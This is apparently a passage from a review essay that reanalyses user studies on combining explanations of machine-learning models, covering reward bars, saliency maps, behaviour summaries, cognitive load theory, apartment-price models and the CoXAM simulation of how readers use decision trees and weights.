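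People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (F = 8.369, p = .005). If the explanations made no difference, F, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, would be at least this large in about one experiment in 200. The published sums of squares imply a large gap of about 23 points between the two averages.

But reward bars alone could account for the whole gap. According to the 2019 abstract, the combination was "needed" for a significant improvement over no explanation. This means that neither explanation by itself was significantly better than none, which doesn't show that the combination beat either of them.

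The researchers pooled the groups to estimate the effect of each explanation. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, described the agent better than people who didn't (F = 6.454, p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps showed a weaker effect that missed the usual threshold for significance (F = 3.001, p = .086). The average benefits calculated from these F values are about 14 points for reward bars and 10 for saliency maps. Together they roughly equal the 23-point gap between the group that saw both explanations and the group that saw neither, as they must when the four groups are almost equal in size.

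The 10 points that saliency maps add are an average over people with and without reward bars, and the benefit could be much smaller for those who have them. If the maps add the full 10 points for people who already have reward bars, the combination is worth showing. Anderson and colleagues don't report a comparison between people with both explanations and people with only reward bars. It would probably have been inconclusive. The groups had 30 and 32 people, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 31 points. The standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, so a gap of 10 would not be significant. The true gap would have to be about 22 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

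As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, people who had only saliency maps saw one row of them, for the action the agent took. People with both explanations could see up to four rows. Any advantage for the combination might therefore come from having more maps.

The ideas people mentioned show more directly what they learned from each explanation. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. So had all eight people who noticed a flaw in the agent. The flaw was that its forecasts still included penalties for attacking its friends, which it had sometimes done at random during training but no longer did. The bars showed these penalties directly.

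Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent became reckless when it was about to die, but the evidence is weak. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, ten had seen saliency maps. Half of all participants had seen them, so if the maps made no difference, there would still be about a 15% chance of ten or more. The researchers also picked this idea out of 18 that they coded.

The scoring favoured reward bars in one respect. It gave 25 points for stating that the agent maximises its score, and people who saw the bars had an obvious reason to write this because the bars are forecasts of the score. About 58% of people with reward bars did so, compared with 16% of people without. This difference accounts for roughly 10 of the 14 points that reward bars added on average. The statement is correct, but it does little to help someone predict which fort the agent will attack.

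### How well people predicted its attacks

Anderson and colleagues analysed the predictions separately. People predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, so they had to rely on what they remembered from earlier explanations. The test resembles Hase and Bansal's forward test in this respect. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, no group improved over time, and no group was consistently more accurate than the others.

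Reward bars helped most when the map contained an enemy tank. Many people expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened a friendly city, but the agent ignored tanks unless there was nothing else to attack. None of its six types of reward concerned tanks, and people who studied the bars could see that destroying a fort was worth more. The two groups with reward bars predicted best at all three decisions of this kind. One of these decisions was still so counter-intuitive that 77% of participants got it wrong.

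The tenth decision comes closest to showing that the two explanations complement each other. The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar forts. Everyone who saw only reward bars predicted wrongly. Some people with both explanations predicted correctly, and one of them combined the two, reasoning that the agent pays attention to its own health and so would choose a target that offered enough reward without too much damage. But even the group with both explanations was no more accurate than random guessing among the four quarters, which would score 25%.

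At three other decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. The researchers attribute this to the amount of information people with both had to deal with. Chance could also plausibly explain the pattern. If the four groups ranked in random order at every decision, it would appear at three or more of the 14 decisions about one time in ten.

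Anderson and colleagues argue that adding up all 14 decisions would hide real effects, because different explanations help in different situations. They may be right, but anyone choosing a display in advance needs to know which one works best across the situations they will face. The researchers write that it "remains unclear" whether reward bars helped people predict the agent's actions, and the results for the combination are no clearer. People with both explanations described the agent much better than people with neither, but had no consistent advantage in predicting its actions.

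### Adding a local explanation to a summary of behaviour

Saliency maps and reward bars are both local explanations. Three later experiments, published in two papers, combined a local explanation with a global one, and the case that these two kinds complement each other is stronger. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* that a collection of clips can show how an agent behaves in many situations but not which information it used, which a saliency map can show for one situation at a time.

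Such a collection is called a behaviour summary, or strategy summary. An agent may go through thousands of situations, most of them uneventful, so a program has to choose a few to show. Huber and colleagues used a method called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks moments when the choice of action matters most according to the agent's own forecasts. They measured importance as

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

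The difference between the forecasts for two moves may be small in an empty corridor but large at a junction where one path leads to a ghost. The program also skips moments that closely resemble ones it has already picked.

The agents were neural networks that played the video game Pacman. One learned from the ordinary score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The researchers recruited 133 people online and divided them into four groups. Two groups watched summary clips of important moments in the agent's play, and two watched clips of random moments. In each pair, one group saw the clips with green saliency maps laid over them, and the other saw the clips alone. No group saw only saliency maps, since a saliency map has to belong to some moment.

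In one task, participants selected up to three objects that mattered most to an agent's strategy, such as ghosts or cherries, and described the strategy in writing. In the other, they watched summaries of two agents, chose which one they would want to play on their behalf, and earned a bonus if they picked the higher-scoring agent.

Important moments helped in both tasks, but saliency maps added little. With important moments, people earned 2.50 points for selecting objects when they had no saliency maps and 2.55 when they did. They picked the better agent in 70% of comparisons without the maps and 71% with them. The largest gain was in scores for the written descriptions, which rose from 1.50 to 2.13 points (p = .088). That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement, and would be about twice as large in an ordinary two-sided test.

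One-sided tests can also hide harm. When people watched random moments, adding saliency maps lowered their score for selecting objects from 1.50 to 0.73. The test for an improvement gave a p-value of .965, so a test for a decline would have given about .035. With so many comparisons, the decline could easily be due to chance, but the evidence for it is as strong as any of the evidence that saliency maps helped.

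Huber and colleagues conclude that their results support combining saliency maps with summaries of important moments, because the group with both scored highest. That group led the group with only summaries by 0.05 points on one measure and one percentage point on another, which is too little to justify the conclusion. They have better evidence that the two explanations contain different information. People with saliency maps more often realised that the agents attended mainly to the area around Pacman, and people with summaries more often identified the agents' goals. However, fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the saliency maps, and some participants complained that the maps' green areas were hard to follow in a moving video.

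The follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), tried to fix these problems by replacing saliency maps with reward bars, shown beside still images. There were again four groups, which saw either important or ordinary moments, with or without reward bars. One experiment used Pacman and had 159 participants after exclusions. The other used a simulated motorway and had 127.

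The four motorway agents earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. An agent called "Fast and Furious", for example, received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. Participants saw two types of reward at a time and said which one the agent preferred, or that it was indifferent. In the Pacman experiment, participants did the same for normal pills, power pills, ghosts and dying.

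In both experiments, people who saw reward bars identified the agents' preferences better than people who saw only a summary, whichever moments the summary contained (p < .02 on the motorway and p < .001 in Pacman). Summaries of important moments helped more than summaries of ordinary ones in Pacman (p = .002), but there was no detectable difference on the motorway.

People did better with the combination of important moments and reward bars than with the summary alone. Reward bars were the better component, though, and people did not do significantly better in either experiment with reward bars for important moments than with reward bars for ordinary ones. Septon and colleagues point out that the combination had the highest score on some harder questions, where an agent had only a slight preference. The last two rows of the table give their examples.

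| | Ordinary moments | Important moments | Ordinary moments with local explanation | Important moments with local explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues: selecting key objects (points) | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.73 | 2.55 |
| Huber and colleagues: picking the better agent | 54% | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| Septon and colleagues: "Fast and Furious" prefers speed to changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
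| Septon and colleagues: a Pacman agent prefers ghosts to normal pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

The strongest support for the combination comes from the "Fast and Furious" question, where it led reward bars with ordinary moments by 11 percentage points. But the confidence intervals overlap widely (41–69% and 34–54%), and the researchers selected this question from many. In the Pacman example, the combination did no better than the summary of important moments alone, and both scores were slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing among the three answers.

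Two features of the design make these results harder to interpret. First, the groups without reward bars watched short videos, while the groups with them saw only a still image from the middle of each video. People who received the combination therefore didn't see the moments before and after, which may have made the summary less useful to them. Second, the task suited reward bars unusually well, because a participant deciding whether an agent prefers speed to changing lanes can compare the bars with those labels. Septon and colleagues suggest that this is why the choice of moments mattered less than in earlier studies. A second explanation can add little when the first nearly shows the answer, so the results may understate how much the combination could help in a task where neither explanation is enough alone.

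### Recognising what an agent wants and predicting what it will do

Of these experiments, only the one with the strategy game measured prediction, by asking people which quarter of the map the agent would attack. Its written descriptions measured understanding. Huber and colleagues measured whether people could identify an agent's strategy and choose the better of two agents, and Septon and colleagues measured whether people recognised an agent's priorities.

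Knowing an agent's priorities can help people predict its behaviour, but other facts matter too. An agent that prefers ghosts to pills may still turn towards a pill if the nearest ghost is far away. One of Septon and colleagues' Pacman agents received 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for a ghost. It concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them, though someone who knew only the point values might expect it to chase ghosts.

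Huber and colleagues review two earlier studies in which people saw a summary of an agent's behaviour and then predicted its actions. People predicted better when the method for selecting the summary's moments matched the way they generalised from examples. An experimenter could test the combination similarly by showing people the summary, the local explanations or both, then pausing the game at new moments and asking them to predict the agent's next move.

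## The view that several explanations overload the reader

Every explanation takes attention and memory to read. The argument that a second explanation can't make predictions worse leaves out this effort. According to the overload view, the effort of reading one more explanation eventually outweighs what it adds.

Someone in Hase and Bansal's Composite condition has to predict the network's output for an edited film review. They might first read the word weights and work out which words count toward which label. They then have to remember this while they read the Anchor rule, which has a different format and meaning, and then the prototype and the decision boundary explanation. Finally, they compare the edited review with the original and decide what still applies. By then they may have forgotten the weight of the one word that changed, which they would have remembered if they had seen only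 the weights.

A toy calculation shows when this kind of displacement does harm. Suppose a reader can keep four facts in mind, and an explanation contains four facts, three of which help with the next prediction. The reader retains all three. A second explanation contains four more facts, but only one of them helps. The screen now holds four useful facts instead of three, yet a reader who retains four of the eight at random keeps only two useful ones on average. In general, a reader with room for K facts who sees N facts, U of them useful, retains on average

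K × U / N

useful facts once N is larger than K. When the display already fills the reader's memory, another explanation helps only if a larger share of its facts is useful than in the display so far.

The calculation predicts that accuracy should rise as long as the reader can keep everything in mind, then fall as less useful material is added. It assumes that readers retain facts at random. Real readers don't, and someone who can tell which facts matter will do better than it predicts.

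### Cognitive load theory

The idea comes from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller set out in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988). According to the theory, people process new material in working memory, which holds very little at once, so they learn less when a task fills it with something else. Sweller argued that students who solve conventional problems by working backwards from the goal are so occupied with searching for a solution that they learn little about the structure of such problems.

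Chandler and Sweller applied the theory to teaching materials in *Cognitive Load Theory and the Format of Instruction* (1991), which reports six experiments with lessons on electrical engineering and biology. They found that people learn less when they have to combine separate sources in their heads, such as a diagram and a block of text that make sense only together. Writing the text into the diagram reduces this problem, which is called the split-attention effect. People also learned less when a diagram they could already understand came with a commentary, even one written into the diagram. This is called the redundancy effect, and the remedy is to delete the commentary, because readers spend effort on the repeated content and on checking that it matches.

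The split-attention and redundancy effects lead to different predictions about explanations shown side by side. Saliency maps and reward bars for a game-playing agent contain different information, and a reader who wants to use both has to work out how they relate. If split attention is the problem, one merged display should work better than two panels with the same content. But if LIME gives its largest weight to "bittersweet" and Anchor's rule is also "bittersweet", either is enough for a reader who only wants to know which word mattered most. The redundancy effect predicts that this reader would do better with just one of them.

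Most of the research behind these effects tested what people had learned after the lesson ended, so it applies most directly to forward tests that rely on memory. If the explanation stays on the screen, people can check what they have forgotten, and a heavy load may slow them down rather than make them less accurate.

### What would demonstrate overload

To show that several explanations overload people, an experimenter has to find that as the content grows, people take longer or report more effort and also predict the model less accurately. Neither result is enough by itself, because people might take longer doing useful extra work, and they might predict less accurately because the added explanation is misleading. The larger display should include everything in the smaller one, or the loss of accuracy might come from whatever the experimenter left out. The evidence would be stronger if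 accuracy recovered when the experimenter lightened the load without changing the content, for instance by giving people more time.

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) states the accuracy condition formally. The explanation is a set of rules that a program has learned, and B is the most complex set people can take in. The hypothesis is that when the set's complexity |S| exceeds B, the explanatory effect is negative, meaning that people who studied the rules do worse afterwards than people who learned without them. This test is stricter than necessary for a combination of explanations, because two explanations can overload people who still do better than they would with none, as long as they would have done better still with only one.

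Researchers sometimes suggest that overload caused a result without having measured overload. Anderson and colleagues did this for the three decisions that people with both saliency maps and reward bars predicted worst. Overload could also explain Hase and Bansal's null result, but another possible reason is that the explanations told people nothing new.

### Predicting a model of apartment prices

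The best evidence that extra content can make people predict a model worse comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The model was a linear regression that estimated the prices of New York apartments, and its simpler version used only two features:

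price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, this gives $840,000. The other version kept these numbers and added six more features, such as the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers chose typical apartments for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. Some people saw the model's internals, meaning the multiplier for each feature and the sum. Others saw the same apartments and model outputs but not the calculation. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

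The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of these four groups and in a fifth that had no model. People studied ten apartments along with the model's outputs, then guessed what the model would predict for new ones before being shown its prediction. The second experiment repeated this with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people. The figures in the table come from the version of the paper published in 2021 and give the average distance between people's guesses and the model's output on ten typical apartments.

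| | New York prices | Prices scaled down |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, internals visible | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Two features, internals hidden | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Eight features, internals hidden | $239,000 | $22,000 |
| Eight features, internals visible | $261,000 | $26,000 |

People who saw the internals of the two-feature model predicted it far better than everyone else (p < .001 in both experiments), while people who saw the internals of the eight-feature model did worst. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed the second result only after looking at the data, and they tested it by comparing that group with the other three combined (p < .001 again). Those three include the group that did best, so the test doesn't establish that showing the internals did any harm.

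The right comparison for that is between the two groups given the eight-feature model, because one saw everything the other did plus the calculation. Seeing the calculation made people's guesses worse by $22,000. The researchers report no test of this difference, but their other statistics imply a standard error of about $10,000, so the difference is about 2.1 standard errors from zero (p ≈ .04). In the second experiment it was about three standard errors from zero, though the published averages are rounded too coarsely for a precise figure. One marginal result from a comparison chosen afterwards would be weak evidence, but both experiments showed the same effect. With the two-feature model, however, seeing the calculation improved people's guesses by $74,000.

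People did badly with the eight-feature calculation even though it gave them enough information to work out the model's output almost exactly. The multipliers for bathrooms and floor area were the same in both versions, and both versions rounded to the same price on these apartments. Someone who used only those two multipliers and the fixed deduction would therefore have been within $100,000 of the model every time, whereas the average guess was off by $261,000. In principle a reader can ignore an unhelpful addition, but these readers had no way to know which six lines they could skip.

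The experiments meet the accuracy condition for overload but not the load condition, because the researchers didn't measure how people went about the task. People may have lost track of a long sum, or they may have decided not to work through it, since everyone was paid the same whatever they answered. The eight-feature model also subtracts money for each additional room, which the researchers suspect people found confusing or took for a mistake. The display added terms to a single explanation rather than combining explanations from different methods.

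### Overlooking the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues first used information overload to explain a different result. After guessing the model's output and then seeing it, people estimated the apartment's value themselves. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. A sensible estimate would be lower, but people who could see the model's internals stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't (p = .003 in the first experiment and p < .001 in the second). The researchers proposed that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout.

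However, overload doesn't explain the results of the first experiment very well. People who saw two multipliers valued the apartment at $1.48 million on average, and people who saw eight valued it at $1.38 million. If the amount of detail were the whole problem, the people who saw eight should have been further off. The researchers suggest that anchoring also played a part. People who saw two multipliers had just predicted the model well, so they had a high number in mind when they made their own estimate.

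In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing the model's internals no longer made any detectable difference. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed that anchor by not asking people to guess the model's output. It used only the two-feature model and warned half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people valued the apartment at $1.43 million with the internals visible and $1.32 million with them hidden. With the warning, both groups valued it at $1.27 million.

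This is good evidence that the display had drawn attention away from the layout. The evidence is weaker for a second odd apartment, where the warning reduced the gap from about $110,000 to $50,000, or only about 1.4 standard errors by a rough calculation from the published statistics.

None of this shows that people predicted the model's output badly. Someone can know exactly what price the model will predict for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and still fail to notice that the price is absurd. In the 2021 version, "information overload" means too many items competing for visual attention, not too great a demand on working memory.

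### What slows people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured both time and accuracy. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take long breaks. An imaginary system recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. The explanation was a set of rules. For example, one rule recommended dairy or vegetables if it was rainy and the alien was grumpy, or if the alien was calm. With the rules in view, people predicted the system's recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation was right, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether it was right.

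The researchers varied the length of the explanation, how often terms recurred and how many new concepts it defined. They call the new concepts cognitive chunks, after George Miller's research on working memory in the 1950s. Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, but that one item can be a chunk made of several smaller ones, so nine letters are easier to remember as three familiar acronyms.

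New concepts slowed people down the most. Each one added about six seconds, so people took about 24 seconds longer with five concepts than with one. Lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added only eight or nine seconds, and repeating terms had no detectable effect. People also rated explanations with more lines or more concepts as harder to use.

Accuracy changed much less. After correcting for the large number of tests, Lage and colleagues found that no kind of complexity had a significant effect on it. The strongest sign of harm came from rules that listed five options in the recommendation instead of two. The estimates for that change correspond to a fall in accuracy from 90% to about 86%, with uncorrected p-values of .011 for medicines and .077 for meals. The estimates for going from one new concept to five correspond to a fall from 90% to about 89%, though the data for either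 domain are also consistent with a fall to about 85%.

This experiment shows that explanations can add to the reader's load, but not that they overload the reader. Lage and colleagues think the difficulty slowed people down rather than making them less accurate because they had been told to put accuracy before speed. The experiment also excluded everyone who couldn't do the task during practice. An earlier report of the project, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found a similar pattern and suggests that a complicated explanation may sometimes help by forcing people to think more slowly and carefully.

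If Lage and colleagues' result carries over to combinations, adding a new method should burden readers more than adding lines to a method they already know. Readers of Hase and Bansal's Composite have to understand a weight, a sufficient condition, a similarity and a minimal edit, which are much more like new concepts than extra lines. This is an extrapolation, because Lage and colleagues tested only rules.

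Lage and colleagues also found that people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept wherever it was needed than when a separate line defined it and the rules referred to it by name. They had expected the opposite. They suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan, which is close to the split attention that Chandler and Sweller describe. Familiar concepts may be different, since Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made predictions faster.

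### Measuring the load of an explanation

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to estimate how demanding a display is before testing it on anyone. It applies to models that use a separate curve for each feature and add up the values. According to *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024), the method counts the visual chunks in each line chart, then produces a mixture of simple multipliers and less curvy charts that balances the load on the reader against accuracy. A designer could use such a count to compare one detailed chart with two simple ones.

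Bo and colleagues use an even simpler count, the number of factors a reader has to remember. One global explanation with a multiplier for each of n features has n factors, while separate local explanations for N cases have N × n. With four features and 16 cases, that is 4 factors for the global explanation and 64 for the local ones. By this count, someone who studies many local explanations from a single method already has a lot to remember before anyone adds a second method.

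These counts describe the explanation, not its reader. In the results for alien meals and medicines, a new concept was about six times as demanding for people as a new line, so anyone who counted them equally would misjudge which display was harder. Experience also matters, because someone who has used word weights for a month no longer has to work out what they mean.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images. The clinicians first worked without help, then received diagnoses from a neural network that was right 81% of the time. Later rounds added the probability of each diagnosis, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location. Each round had ten images, and afterwards the clinicians rated their mental demand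 and stress on five-point scales.

Mental demand didn't rise as the explanations accumulated. Compared with the round that gave only a diagnosis, it was 0.04 points lower with probabilities, 0.18 lower with the location and 0.11 lower with the confidence areas, and none of these changes was significant. The last estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a large increase is unlikely. These results don't support the claim in Rezaeian and colleagues' discussion that the most detailed version increased mental demand. Stress was higher in all three rounds, by 0.21, 0.39 and 0.21 points. Only the middle increase, when the location first appeared, was significant (p = .015), and it would not remain significant after correction for the six comparisons.

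The clinicians all went through the rounds in the same order, so practice may have hidden an increase in mental demand, and tiredness may have added to the stress. They were also diagnosing patients with the network's help, not predicting its output. The study therefore measures how demanding people find explanations as more are added, and it gives little sign that the clinicians were overloaded.

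### When more complete explanations help

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) found in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* that complete explanations were important for building an accurate picture of how a recommender system worked. They varied both how sound and how complete the explanations were. As Lage and colleagues summarise it, a sound explanation tells nothing but the truth and a complete one tells the whole truth. Lage and colleagues also cite two papers in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret than smaller ones.

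This counts against any simple rule that shorter explanations are better, but it doesn't refute the overload view. The study was qualitative and assessed how well people understood the recommender, not how well they predicted its outputs.

The recommender and apartment-price results may also differ because the extra content was more useful in the recommender. A more complete explanation can supply information that readers would otherwise have to guess. The six additional multipliers for apartment prices added little useful information, because they rarely changed the model's output by much, but readers still had to deal with them. In the toy calculation, the recommender's extra facts would raise the share of useful content, while the extra multipliers would lower it. If so, the number of explanations on a screen is a poor guide to whether they will overload people, and a designer would do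 better to ask how often the next explanation would change a reader's prediction.

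## The view that readers choose one explanation instead of integrating several

A person can understand every explanation on a screen and still use only one of them. A reader with a decision tree and a set of weights for a wine classifier may ignore the weights because the tree is quicker to follow. Another may read both, find that the tree points to Type 1 and the weights to Type 2, and have no way to resolve the conflict except to pick one. Unlike readers in the overload view, both have enough memory for the information but don't combine it.

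Suppose people predict a model correctly with probability *a* from explanation A and *b* from explanation B, and a reader who has both uses A in a share *q* of cases. If the reader's choice has nothing to do with which explanation is right in a given case, their expected accuracy is

q × a + (1 − q) × b

This always lies between *a* and *b*. A reader can exceed both by integrating the explanations, or without integrating them, by knowing which one to trust in which case. An overloaded reader can fall below both.

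The results for Hase and Bansal's Composite loosely fit this pattern. Each of its four estimated changes in accuracy is within the range for the single explanations or less than 1.5 points outside it. But the intervals around these estimates are wide enough to be consistent with overload or modest integration too. A sharper test would use inputs for which two explanations imply different outputs, and check which explanation people's answers match.

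### How people reason with a tree and with weights

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim's study of wine and mushroom classifiers comes closest to showing what readers do with each kind of explanation. Before the main experiment, they asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting the network's output and then trying to change it. Each student used the weights and the tree one after the other, on either wine or mushrooms.

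When students could see the tree, they followed its questions from the top down until they reached an answer. When it was hidden, they tried to retrace the same path from memory. One student compared a value with 0.56 instead of the correct threshold of 0.72, and another couldn't remember which attribute came next.

Students used the weights in two ways. Some roughly multiplied the larger weights by the attribute values and judged whether the sum was above or below zero, which became difficult when the sum was close to zero. Others skipped the multiplication and remembered only which attributes pushed toward which type. They then looked at the bars showing whether each value was high or low, and formed an impression of which type the attributes favoured overall. Bin Rawshan and colleagues call this second strategy feature attribution.

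To change the output, students reversed these procedures. With the weights, they estimated how far the sum was from zero and changed an influential attribute enough to push the sum past zero, by calculation or by feel. With the tree, they moved an attribute across a threshold, usually one at the top or bottom of the path. Some students repeated an edit from an earlier case, which took almost no effort but might not work for the new one.

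None of these strategies combines the tree with the weights. Students had little chance to do so in the interviews, because they finished with one explanation before they saw the other.

### Predictions with one kind of explanation and with a mixture

The main experiment put 340 people recruited online into groups that saw the tree, the weights or an interleaved mixture. Everyone made 40 predictions with feedback, then 40 edits without feedback. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others.

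People with the tree predicted correctly in 78.7% of mushroom trials when they could see it and 63.9% when they couldn't. On wine, their accuracy dropped by 11 points. Accuracy did not differ significantly between visible and hidden trials for people with the weights or people with the mixture. The better explanation depended on the data. When the explanation was visible, the tree beat the weights on mushrooms by 78.7% to 65.6%. When it was hidden, the weights beat the tree on wine by 72.3% to 63.9%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the mushroom classifier suits a tree because its attributes combine less linearly and its tree is slightly smaller.

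A mixture could therefore have protected people from getting the wrong explanation for their data. But Bin Rawshan and colleagues report no significant advantage for the mixture over either explanation alone, in prediction or in editing. They discuss only differences with p < .005. Judging by the 8.4-point gap they report for wine, two groups had to differ by about 7 or 8 points to reach that threshold, so they could have left out a smaller benefit or loss.

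People who saw a mixture of explanations were also at a built-in disadvantage compared with people who always saw the better one. If they used each explanation as effectively as the single-explanation groups did, they would score 78.7% in mushroom trials with the tree and 65.6% in those with the weights, for an average of about 72%. They would therefore do worse than people who always saw the tree, even if they weren't overloaded or confused. To match that group, they would have to recall the tree when the screen showed the weights.

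The null result for visibility in the mixed group is unsurprising for a similar reason. If seeing the tree helps by 11 to 15 points and seeing the weights doesn't help, the average benefit across a mixture of the two is only about 5 to 7 points.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also varied how complicated each explanation was. Some people saw a tree two questions deep and others a tree three deep, and the number of weights that mattered was either three or six. The difference in complexity had no significant effect on accuracy, so readers don't seem to have been close to being overwhelmed.

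### A model of a reader who counts the cost of time

To explain these results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a program that simulates a person reasoning with a tree, weights or both. The program stores each weight and each part of the tree as a separate item in memory. An item's activation determines whether the simulated person can recall it:

A = ln(Σ_j Δt_j^(−0.5)) − m + noise

Here Δt_j is the time since the item's j-th use, and *m* is the number of ways the item doesn't match what the person is trying to recall. Frequent and recent use raises activation. Recall fails if activation is below a threshold that varies between people.

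The simulated person then turns what they have read or recalled into evidence for one answer. The stronger the evidence, the faster they answer and the more likely they are to be correct. Evidence from the tree is stronger when the attributes are far from their thresholds, and evidence from the weights is stronger when most contributions support the same answer.

Finally, the program chooses a strategy according to its value:

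V = U − γ × T

*U* is the probability of a correct prediction, or of a successful edit, and *T* is the expected time in seconds. γ is how much probability of success a person would give up to save one second. Someone with γ = 0.01 would spend an extra ten seconds on a case only if this raised their chance of being right by at least ten percentage points. A small neural network learns by trial and error which strategy tends to have the highest value, starting with training on other datasets.

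Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted a memory threshold, time penalty and noise level for each participant, then compared simulated and human accuracy across twelve combinations of dataset, explanation and visibility. The two correlated at 0.91 for predictions, with a typical difference of 1.8 percentage points, and at 0.72 for edits, with a typical difference of 5.5 points.

### When tracing the tree is worth the lost accuracy

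For people in the mixed group, the fitted program mostly chose tree tracing, on both wine and mushrooms. On wine, in the simulations with a visible explanation, feature attribution was more accurate than tree tracing (75.5% versus 72.1%) but slower (11.1 seconds versus 9.1).

The two strategies have equal value when

0.755 − 11.1γ = 0.721 − 9.1γ

which gives γ = 0.034 / 2.0 = 0.017. Tree tracing is the rational choice for anyone who would give up more than 1.7 percentage points of accuracy to save a second. When the explanation is hidden, the accuracies are 73.5% and 65.5%, and the same two-second saving is worthwhile only at a cost of 4 points per second. The appendix also gives separate times for visible and hidden trials, which put the two break-even points at about 1.4 and 3.0 points per second.

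Over 40 predictions, a reader who traced the tree would save about 80 seconds but get one to three fewer answers right. Everyone received £7.00 for a session that lasted 51 minutes on average, so someone who wanted to earn more per hour had a reason to trace the tree anyway. If this account is right, paying people for correct answers should lead them to use the weights more again on the wine data.

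Readers may not have given up any accuracy in the visible trials. The standard errors are 1.3 points for tree tracing and 1.9 for feature attribution, so the 3.4-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. If the two strategies were equally accurate, tree tracing would be better for anyone who places any value on saving time. The evidence for the 8-point gap in the hidden trials is stronger.

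The editing task gives a more worrying example. In the mixed group, the program strongly favoured pushing an attribute across one of the tree's thresholds. On the wine data, with the explanation visible, simulated edits of this kind flipped the network's output 33.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% for edits based on an impression of the weights. At 1.7 points per second, crossing a threshold would have to save ten seconds to make up for the difference.

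Readers could not notice the difference because they received no feedback on their edits. The tree was also misleading. Edits across a threshold changed the tree's prediction 61.3% of the time, almost twice as often as they changed the network's output. Edits based on the weights changed the answer predicted by the weights 55.8% of the time. A reader who judged each strategy by its own explanation would therefore have thought the tree slightly better, when it was much worse.

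### How firmly the choice is established

Bin Rawshan and colleagues used a fitted program to infer that people in the mixed group chose the tree, but nobody observed them choosing it. The program assumes that each person picks a single strategy per trial by weighing accuracy against time. It also predicts the times, which include a fixed one second for each item read and two seconds for each calculation. If readers can take in three bars at a glance, feature attribution is faster than predicted and the case for tree tracing is weaker.

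People's predictions give little direct evidence of which explanation they used. The researchers chose test cases so that the tree and the weights each matched the network's output 90% of the time. The two can therefore disagree on at most 20% of cases, or 8 of a person's 40 predictions. On the rest, a reader should give the same answer whether they follow the tree or the weights.

The published measures of fit support this. The negative log-likelihood is lower when a program assigns more probability to the answers a person actually gave, and a program that gives every answer a 50% chance scores 27.7 over 40 predictions. For the mixed group on wine, a program that always follows the tree scored 26.2 and one that always follows the weights scored 26.8. These scores are nearly equal, and both are only slightly better than chance. CoXAM scored 20.2, which is equivalent to assigning a probability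 of about 60% to each answer the person gave.

On mushrooms, the tree fitted the mixed group better than the weights did (29.7 against 35.5, where lower is better). A program that ignored both explanations and compared each mushroom with similar earlier cases fitted better still, at 27.2, so some people may have learned more from the feedback than from the explanations.

The edits are more informative, because a person must choose one of six attributes to change. For the mixed group on wine, CoXAM scored 45.0, well below random choice (71.7) and a program that favours attributes with a large influence on the network (54.7). This is decent evidence that CoXAM captures something about how people edit, though it doesn't compare people who use one explanation with people who combine two.

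The mixed group also had less practice with each explanation. According to the activation formula, halving an item's uses at similar delays halves the sum inside the logarithm. This lowers activation by ln 2, or about 0.69, the same loss as if every use had happened four times as long ago. For example, four uses 100 seconds ago give an activation of ln(0.4) = −0.92, and two such uses give ln(0.2) = −1.61. Ignoring noise, a person with a recall threshold of −1.2 would remember the item in the first case and forget it in the second.

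Practice could also turn a slight preference into a settled one. Recalling an explanation strengthens the memory of it, so someone who relies on the tree in trials where the explanations are hidden will keep remembering the tree while their memory of the weights fades. They might then appear to have chosen one explanation when they have actually forgotten the other.

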